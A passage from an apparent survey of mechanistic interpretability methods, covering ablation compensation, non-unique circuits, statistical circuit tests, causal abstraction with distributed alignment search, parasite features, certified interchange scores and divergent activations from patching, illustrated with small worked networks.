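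Researchers have not established why networks compensate for damage they never encounter in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without it.

### Does ablation describe the intact network?

An ablation changes the inputs to later components, and some respond by doing something new. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is then the attention layer that produced it in the intact network or the layers that produce it after the ablation.

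The total effect of an ablation shows what the network would do without a component. This is a fact about the intact network, because its own equations determine how later components respond, but it doesn't show what the component did in the original run. In the "backup" network, A produced the whole output, yet its total effect is zero, while its direct effect, with B held at its original value, is 1. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it does little, and add that more important components may be more robust to ablation.

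Direct effects can't simply replace total effects. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit act through the name movers, so their contribution disappears if a researcher holds every later head fixed. The definition of an actual cause allows the researcher to hold the backups fixed and let the name movers respond, but the researcher has to know which heads are backups.

Compensation also complicates searches that remove components one after another. Once an algorithm such as ACDC has removed some edges, it measures the remaining ones in an altered network. McGrath and colleagues, who came across the Hydra effect while working on a similar algorithm, note that such searches still get some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

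### Two circuits that fit equally well

Redundancy creates another problem even when a researcher measures every effect correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with a network identical to the "either suffices" version. The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. The researcher tests each one by setting every unit outside it to 0 and comparing the output with the full network's.

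If the circuit contains only A, Y equals A, which equals X. The same holds for B, so both circuits are perfectly faithful, as is {A, B}. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.

Researchers often break such ties by choosing the smallest circuit. Here that eliminates {A, B} but leaves both {A} and {B}. Exchanging A and B doesn't change the network, so any criterion that treats the two units alike will rank {A} and {B} equally. Researchers could break the tie by taking the unit that comes first in the code, but they would learn nothing about the network from that choice.

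Interventions on single units show which circuit is correct. The next table gives each circuit's prediction for Y, assuming that intervening on a unit outside the circuit has no effect.

| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| do(A = 0) | X | 0 | X | X |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| do(B = 0) | X | X | 0 | X |
| do(B = 1) | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

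Only {A, B} gives the correct prediction in every row. In the row for do(A = 0), Y does not change. To a researcher searching for important units, this suggests that A is unnecessary, but in a test of the circuit {A} it is a failed prediction, because that circuit implies that disabling A will set Y to 0.

The paper defines an interpretability task by the causal questions the explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but not increase it. Testing faithfulness without intervening on the circuit's own units involves few causal questions, so several explanations are likely to tie for the lowest error.

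The paper also distinguishes the claim that patching a component has a particular effect from the claim that the component is *the* location of a mechanism. Researchers often conflate the two. The effect has a single correct value because the network and the intervention are fully specified, but the location may not be unique because another component may also be sufficient.

The example is favourable because the interventions to try are obvious. In a transformer, two components may be interchangeable on some prompts and not on others, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open how to find interventions that separate them. A list of units also omits how the units interact. {A, B} would be the right answer both for the network in which A and B are independent copies and for the "backup" network, in which A inhibits B. A circuit must include the edge from A to B to distinguish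 the two networks.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how large this problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed.

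They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates whose values match the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from an algorithm gave no unique answer either. Two ways to compute XOR for inputs P and Q are:

- (P OR Q) AND NOT (P AND Q)
- (P AND NOT Q) OR (Q AND NOT P)

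These formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, "P OR Q" is 1 in the first formula, while both bracketed terms in the second are 0. Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that behave like these intermediate steps when activations from one input replace those from another. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula. The network could therefore be interpreted as implementing either algorithm, and this ambiguity can get worse when researchers allow more flexible ways of matching neurons to steps.

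As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

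The totals partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues counted. They treated two circuits that differ by one harmless edge as separate, and matching a logic gate's four input combinations is an easy test. The finding about the two formulas is more serious because it doesn't depend on counting small variations. It shows that incompatible accounts of the same computation can both pass a stricter test that uses interventions.

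We don't know whether this carries over to language models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits. As a step toward an answer, Méloux and colleagues studied a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

### Searching and sampling

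The number of candidates also limits the search for a smallest circuit. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets. This number alone doesn't make the problem hard, since an algorithm might be able to skip nearly all of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham formally studied how hard the problem is in two 2024 papers, and Méloux and colleagues cite their results for the claim that enumerating the circuits of a complex model is intractable.

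Practical methods therefore use shortcuts and can't guarantee that they find the smallest circuit. The shortcuts also make the result depend on incidental choices, such as the order in which ACDC tests edges.

A second source of instability is the sample of prompts. In a later 2025 study, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation and analysed the variance of EAP-IG. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this study for the finding that circuits change with minor experimental choices.

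Using more prompts will reduce this kind of variation, but it won't help researchers choose between {A} and {B}, which fit equally well on every prompt. A researcher who reruns a search and gets a different circuit should therefore check whether the two circuits also differ in their predictions about interventions. If they don't, collecting more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

### Statistical tests for circuits

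Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests of a given circuit:

- Equivalence: on random prompts, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
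- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so the minimality test creates irrelevant edges by adding a random path to the circuit. It then removes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. Repeating this gives a range of changes to expect from removing an irrelevant edge. The test compares the change from removing each original edge with that range and corrects for the number of edges it examines.

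Shi and colleagues tested two circuits built into synthetic models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The synthetic circuits behaved as intended, but none of the other four fully met the ideal. The circuit for induction passed two of the three tests, and the one for completing programming documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the four had little effect on how well they matched the model.

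Passing the equivalence and independence tests can be weak evidence that a circuit is good. The default assumption in both tests is that the circuit is good, and it fails only if the data contradict this, so even a poor circuit can pass when there are few prompts.

Redundancy can also make it impossible to pass all three tests. In the "either suffices" network, with Y as the score, the circuit {A} passes equivalence and minimality but fails independence, because B still gives the right output after A is removed. The circuit {A, B} passes equivalence and independence but fails minimality, because removing either unit alone changes nothing. No other circuit passes all three. A failed test may therefore be due to redundancy in the network rather than a careless search.

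Shi and colleagues also offer two more flexible tests. One checks whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits of a chosen size, and the other checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. The discovered circuits are far from random, so failing the strict tests doesn't make them worthless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a different comparison, with networks that contain no relevant mechanism. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The researcher gives copies of the network random weights, applies the same method to each copy, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If k of n copies do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), so 20 copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05 if none of them scores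 as well.

The paper tried this with sentiment probes on the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. The same comparison would expose a circuit-finding method that produces convincing circuits for random networks. It can't show whether a circuit is unique, because {A} and {B} would both do better than a random network.

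### Stating the assumptions

One response to these problems is to require researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. They also want researchers to list the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They model this proposal on econometrics, where researchers routinely defend such assumptions.

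Lin and Liu list three conditions for activation patching. The circuit must include all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric must capture the behaviour in question. The circuit {A} violates the first condition in the "either suffices" network, and ablating A violates the second in the "backup" network. A high faithfulness score does not rule out either violation, which is the point of their slogan "Validation is not identification".

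Their evidence that researchers neglect such assumptions is limited. A single coder examined ten hand-picked papers and found no section devoted to identification assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections a paper contains. They counted between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers as using a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions. The range comes from two ways of resolving disagreements between the coders.

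The indirect object paper also deserves more credit than Lin and Liu give it when they fault it for not considering parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues did address the problem, though they did not call it an identification assumption. They included eight backup heads in the circuit and, as Shi and colleagues note, evaluated its completeness as well as its faithfulness and minimality.

A more basic objection is that an explanation needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that accepts several explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. They point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly supports this position. It argues that no explanation is correct for every purpose, but that one can be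 objectively best once a researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error.

The comparison with mechanics supports accepting multiple explanations only when they agree on every experiment. {A} and {B} agree when nobody intervenes, so either is good enough for predicting the network's ordinary outputs, but they predict different effects from disabling A. Someone who relies on {A} and disables A to remove the behaviour will find that nothing has changed.

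For that purpose, it is useful to report that either unit suffices and that both must be removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting this way whenever several explanations fit the evidence, by publishing all of them, or as many as the search found, and identifying experiments that could narrow the set.

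## Matching a circuit to a simpler causal model

The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, and the edges between them, show which parts of GPT-2 small matter for the task, but not what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues described what they compute as a procedure that picks the name that occurs only once. This procedure has its own variables, such as "the repeated name", which appear nowhere in the network's code. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small causal model with named variables is true of a large network. It compares the two under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs, because different procedures can give the same answers without interventions.

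### Intervening and translating

Take a network that adds three digits, and an algorithm that does so through a partial sum S:

- Algorithm: S := x1 + x2, then Y := S + x3
- Network: H1 := x1 + x2 and H2 := x3, then Y := H1 + H2

Comparing them requires two translations. The first, τ, turns the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. Here it reads S off H1 and ignores H2. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, so do(H1 = 9) becomes do(S = 9). If one network intervention includes another, their translations must do so too. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

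τ(values in the network under I) = values in the algorithm under ω(I).

Under an exact transformation, intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as applying the translated intervention to the algorithm. On the input (1, 2, 3), do(H1 = 9) makes the network output 9 + 3 = 12, and the network's state translates to S = 9 and Y = 12. Applying do(S = 9) to the algorithm gives the same values. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017 for hard interventions, and Geiger and colleagues extended the definition to interventionals.

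Exactness guarantees that the two models agree, but, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify where the network represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019, adds this. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a function that computes the high-level variable's value from that group alone. The groups can't overlap, and any low-level variables outside them are left out of the algorithm. In the adder, S's group is {H1}, and H2 belongs to no group.

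Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three steps: dropping the leftover variables, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm treats as the same. Merging values can go wrong, as one of their examples seems to show. In it, a network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three units, P := ReLU(x1 − x2), Q := ReLU(x2 − x1) and R := ReLU(x1 + x2), and outputs half their sum. Geiger and colleagues drop R, merge P and Q, and reduce the result to a yes-or-no variable for whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The simplified model then outputs x1 for yes and x2 for no.

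They call this a constructive abstraction, and the simplified model gives the right maximum for every input. But if a researcher takes P = 2 and Q = 0 from a run on (5, 3) and puts them into a run on (1, 4), where R is 5, the network outputs (2 + 0 + 5)/2 = 3.5, while the simplified model with its variable set to "yes" outputs 1. P and Q carry both the size and the sign of the difference between the inputs, and the network uses both.

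### Testing an alignment by swapping values

The swap in the last example is an interchange intervention, or activation patch. To test an alignment, the researcher performs the same swap in both models. The base is the input that each model runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the new value.

In the adder, let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 5). The source input gives H1 = 9 in the network and S = 9 in the algorithm. When these values are swapped into the base runs, both models output 9 + 3 = 12, so the alignment passes this test.

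A regrouped network, with H1 := x1, H2 := x2 + x3 and Y := H1 + H2, also adds correctly, but through a different partial sum. Swapping H1 gives 4 + 5 = 9, swapping H2 gives 1 + 10 = 11, and swapping both gives 14. None of these matches the algorithm's output of 12, so neither the individual units nor the pair corresponds to S.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the researcher aligns S with H1 in the regrouped network, the outputs agree only when the base and source have the same x2. With random digits, IIA is therefore 10%, even though the network's ordinary accuracy is 100%. Ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA in which the base and source are the same input.

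The IIA expected by chance depends on the number of possible outputs. When the only outputs are "true" and "false" and both are equally common, an uninformative alignment still scores about 50%. IIA is also an average, so it can be high even if the alignment always fails on a small group of inputs. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that uses the largest discrepancy instead of the average.

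A researcher can test every case only in a very small system. Geiger and colleagues built one for hierarchical equality, a task whose input is two pairs of objects and whose answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm first checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. The researchers set the weights of a network by hand so that four hidden units check the first pair and four others check the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

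### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Suppose a third adder mixes the partial sum with x3 across two units:

- H1 := 0.6·S − 0.8·x3
- H2 := 0.8·S + 0.6·x3
- Y := −0.2·H1 + 1.4·H2

Here S stands for x1 + x2, which the network doesn't store separately. The output is still S + x3. With the same base and source as before, the hidden state is (−0.6, 4.2) for the base and (1.4, 10.2) for the source.

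| What the researcher swaps | Output (the algorithm gives 12) |
|---|---|
| H1 | 5.6 |
| H2 | 14.4 |
| H1 and H2 | 14 |
| The coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) | 12 |

The coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6·H1 + 0.8·H2, which equals S. Changing this coordinate from 3 to 9 moves the hidden state to (3, 9), and the output becomes −0.6 + 12.6 = 12. A researcher who tests only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that this network has no partial sum.

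Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. DAS then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both hidden states with the same matrix.
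2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the later layers compute the output.
4. Perform the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs agree more closely.

Training adjusts only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed. It needs many pairs because one pair doesn't determine the direction. In the mixed adder, swapping along the direction (−1, 2) also gives 12 for the pair above, but with (4, 5, 3) as the source it gives 9.6 instead of 12.

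Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on feed-forward networks they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. They compared it with a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons, and with the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. The table gives the best first-layer IIA for three candidate algorithms. Chance is 0.50.

| What the algorithm computes first | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neuron alignment |
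|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| A copy of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The DAS scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same data used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat high. Even with this advantage, DAS didn't fit every algorithm equally well, as the third row shows. Its scores were also much lower in later layers. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, the best score was 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third.

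A subspace can match a variable with high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and still store something else. In the subspace for whether the first pair matches, a second rotation did not find the identity of the first object (IIA 0.51), so the network seems to store the relation itself. The result was different for a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace in layer 9 had an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second", but it split almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words (IIA up to 0.98). At that layer, BERT stored the two words separately rather than the relation the researchers had used to describe the subspace.

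The MIB benchmark also has a track for causal variables. Each method receives hidden vectors and a named variable, and must find features that behave like that variable under interchange interventions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons, perhaps because a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations without information about the variable. Arad and colleagues report that the only team on this track in the 2025 shared task beat the baselines by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. It is hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from the network and how much from the more flexible map.

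### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if the map from hidden states to coordinates can be any reversible function. They prove that a map then exists that aligns any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

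- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different hidden states.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values from actual runs, which are the swaps researchers normally test. Roughly, the map can relabel hidden states so that every combination of base and source inputs leads to a state with the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

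The regrouped adder shows why the second assumption matters. Its hidden state is (x1, x2 + x3), so (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) both give (0, 3). After a swap of S, the algorithm's outputs for these two bases differ by 1, but the network's outputs are the same whatever map we choose. If we add a third unit, H3 := x2, that no later unit uses, every input has its own hidden state and the theorem applies, even though the network still never computes x1 + x2.

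The experiments used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. On hierarchical equality, rotations reproduced the pattern from the original DAS study, with much lower IIA in the third layer. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer for the two algorithms that check whether pairs match, so it no longer indicated where the network stores these variables. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. For the algorithm that copies the first object, however, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the hidden states seemed to contain the object's identity.

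They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on identifying indirect objects. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. The non-linear map nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the fit was perfect for models with random weights. The fit was somewhat worse for fully trained small models than for untrained ones.

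The theorem doesn't cover these last results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The results also don't establish a full causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm and the network to agree without interventions, and an untrained model gets the names wrong. IIA over random pairs hardly tests this agreement, because the base and source are almost never identical. A report of IIA should always include the network's ordinary accuracy, which excludes untrained networks but not a trained network that solves the task by another procedure.

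### Restricting the map

There is some evidence for allowing only simple maps between a circuit and a causal model. When Sutter and colleagues tested a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance, which suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

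Whether the restriction to linear maps is reasonable depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. It does mention small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear "onion" representations, and language model features that need several dimensions. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because most methods for finding variables are linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the variable is represented linearly. Otherwise they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that researchers who used probes also faced and never settled.

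A linear map can also mislead. The regrouped adder with the unused unit H3 shows how, using these coordinates:

- S = H1 + H3
- T = H2 − H3
- R = H3

For the base (1, 2, 3), the hidden state is (1, 5, 2) and the coordinates are S = 3, T = 3 and R = 2. The source (4, 5, 5) has S = 9. Swapping S and converting back gives the hidden state (7, 5, 2), and the output is 7 + 5 = 12, as the algorithm requires. The output matches the algorithm for every base and source, so IIA is 100%. But the swap works by reading x2 from a unit that has no effect on the output and changing H1 by the difference between the two values of S.

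Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature combines one direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output, even though the network never uses the first to control the second. They imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on the output. A map that combines this neuron with the model's direction for grammatical number could make it look as if replacing "man" with "woman" changes "is" to "are".

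They also report that DAS found parasite features in trained models on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations, which the theoretical argument also covers. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

One more intervention on the adder shows that the alignment depended on H3, a unit the network doesn't need. If we hold H3 at a constant in both runs, the network still adds correctly, but swapping S now gives 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12. This check is harder in a language model, where a direction may have a small effect on the output or affect other tasks. The next section covers a related problem with patching subspaces.

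### One more input

Even a correct IIA score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. Aligning S with H1 in the regrouped adder works whenever the base and source share the same x2, so IIA is 100% if x2 is 2 in every test input. Adding the single input (4, 5, 5) to the test set is enough to refute the alignment.

Geiger and colleagues note a more general version of this risk. Researchers usually work out what a hidden state means from the inputs that produce it. The alignment fails if two inputs produce the same hidden state but the algorithm assigns them different values, and researchers can miss this if they didn't test both inputs. The code could check all 81 inputs to the handmade network, but language models have too many possible inputs to check them all.

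Testing a random sample of input pairs can bound the failure rate, but it can't rule out failures. A circuit that adds three digits has 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source inputs. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all pairs fail. That still allows almost 3,000 failures, which could all involve the same few inputs.

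Testing on inputs that differ from the training data in a way that shouldn't matter is therefore more informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues did this for indirect objects by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. IIA was low on the new names, but if the map had found a variable for the order of the names, it should have worked with any names. The non-linear maps had done well on unseen prompts in the ordinary test set, so holding out random prompts isn't a strong enough test. Testing on new names is the best practical response to their own theorem, which shows that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases.

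### Certifying an interventional score

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a procedure for assessing how far to trust a score computed from a finite sample of inputs and interventions. It applies to IIA, patching effects and other scores between 0 and 1. The researcher first specifies the distributions from which the inputs and interventions are drawn, and the claim is then about the average score over both.

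If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that 738 tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This guarantee fails if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every test. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version gives wider intervals, with a margin of 0.070 after 2,000 tests, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance.

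A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new score. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method rules out any value whose gambler reaches 20 units.

Asiaee tested both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits, after reducing its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Each interchange intervention swapped every remaining unit with a fixed probability. For the version that kept the units with the most variable activations, the results were:

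| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated fidelity | Tests needed to certify at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.990 | 64 with betting, 1,141 with the simple version |
| 50% | 0.689 | Not certified |

The same simplified network is thus almost perfect or rather poor, depending on how severe the interventions are. More samples would not remove this difference, because the two rows use different intervention distributions. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several such distributions.

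The second experiment restored clean head outputs in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 0.972 of the behaviour, and restoring only three name movers recovered 0.964. With betting, 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 0.90 for the 13 heads, and 110 were enough for the three. This test is a form of denoising, so heads that only guide the name movers add little to the score, and the small difference doesn't show that the other ten heads are unnecessary. The score also counts any recovery above 1 as 1, so it can't show when a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

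The procedure also lets researchers search for failures without biasing the result. They can choose interventions that look likely to fail, mix in some from the original distribution, and weight each score to correct for how often they chose that intervention. In the digit network, this roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify a high score, from 64 to 131, but it was more useful for finding counterexamples. When researchers examine many components and report the best, they need a stricter threshold for each one.

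Asiaee states explicitly that certification solves the estimation problem but not the identification problem. The regrouped adder with the unused unit would receive a certificate at any threshold below 100%, because its true IIA is 100%, but the certificate would not establish whether the network computes x1 + x2.

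## Continuous activations: values that never occur and edges that are never quite absent

The units of the running example take only the values 0 and 1, and its graph has no arrow between A and B. A component of a transformer is usually a vector of hundreds of real numbers, and nearly everything upstream influences it at least slightly. An intervention can therefore put the network in a state where we can learn little about normal use from its behaviour, and the edges left out of a circuit may be weak rather than absent.

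### Values that no input produces

The operation do(Z = z) is defined for any vector z. In the "both needed" network, do(A = 15) is as valid as do(A = 1). Setting A to 15 when X = 0 gives Y = ReLU(15 + 0 − 1) = 14, although Y never exceeds 1 in normal use. Real experiments can be just as extreme. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by up to 15.

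Patching can produce activations that never occur, even when each value is copied from a real run. Suppose a component has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single neurons always stays within the natural activations only if these include every combination of the neurons' values. The running example fails this condition because A and B are always equal in real runs, and patching A makes them differ.

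Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. They compared natural activations with the vectors produced by three methods:

- adding the difference between two conditions' average activations;
- replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it;
- swapping subspaces found by a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

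Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one set of points has to move to become the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some unnatural changes do not affect the next computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Such vectors form the null space of W, and Grant and colleagues consider divergence there harmless to many claims. Their broader category includes any change that leaves the final output the same. Such a change can still alter the layers in between, so it may be harmful to a claim about one of those layers even if it is harmless to a claim about the output.

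Harmful divergence can activate a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with an activation (h1, h2, h3, h4) and three units:

- u1 := ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 := ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 := ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs class A if the three units add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B activation is supposed to change the output to class A.

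| State | Activation | u1, u2, u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the decision in both cases. In the first case, it works only through u3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the decision would mistake this pathway for the network's usual way of recognising class A. The second case is less misleading because u1 also responds to natural class A inputs.

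An intervention may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context signal. On natural activations, the signal has to exceed at least 1.25 before the network predicts C. After the patch in the first case, 0.75 is enough. Tests that keep the signal below 0.75 miss this side effect. Although nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in several and reporting how far it diverges from natural activations.

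### Keeping interventions natural

Penalising divergence during the search for a subspace can reduce it. For each patched vector, Grant and colleagues average natural vectors that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce, then penalise the patched vector's distance from that average. In an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

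They also tested a version of the penalty on artificial data with ten classes. Compared with ordinary DAS training, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces learned with the penalty on one group of classes also worked better on another group.

The penalty lowers the risk but can't exclude hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. An average of natural vectors can be unnatural. In the example above, the two class A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 for this vector, so the network assigns it to class B.

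*The Tangled Web They Weave* avoids overwriting activations altogether. To silence a group of neurons, the method changes the input and lets the change pass through the unmodified network:

1. Calculate how the neurons respond to small changes in the input.
2. Find the smallest change that lowers all their activations at the same rate.
3. Move the input slightly in that direction, run the network and recalculate.
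4. Repeat until the neurons reach zero, then test which other neurons have changed.

Every state along the path comes from some input, though that input need not resemble the data. The method has been tried only on small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. It would also be hard to apply to language models, because there is no continuous path from one word to another. Moving between word embeddings instead would produce vectors that don't correspond to any word.

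A more basic limitation is that changing the input doesn't isolate the effect of one neuron, as a do-operation would. In the running example, lowering A from 1 to 0 requires lowering X, which also lowers B. Y then falls to 0 in both versions of the network, so the method can't tell them apart. It would also report a link from A to B, although neither affects the other. In one of the paper's hand-built networks, the strongest links run in both directions between first-layer neurons and a neuron in a later layer. Since a later neuron can't affect an earlier one, these links show which neurons change together when a feature of the input disappears.

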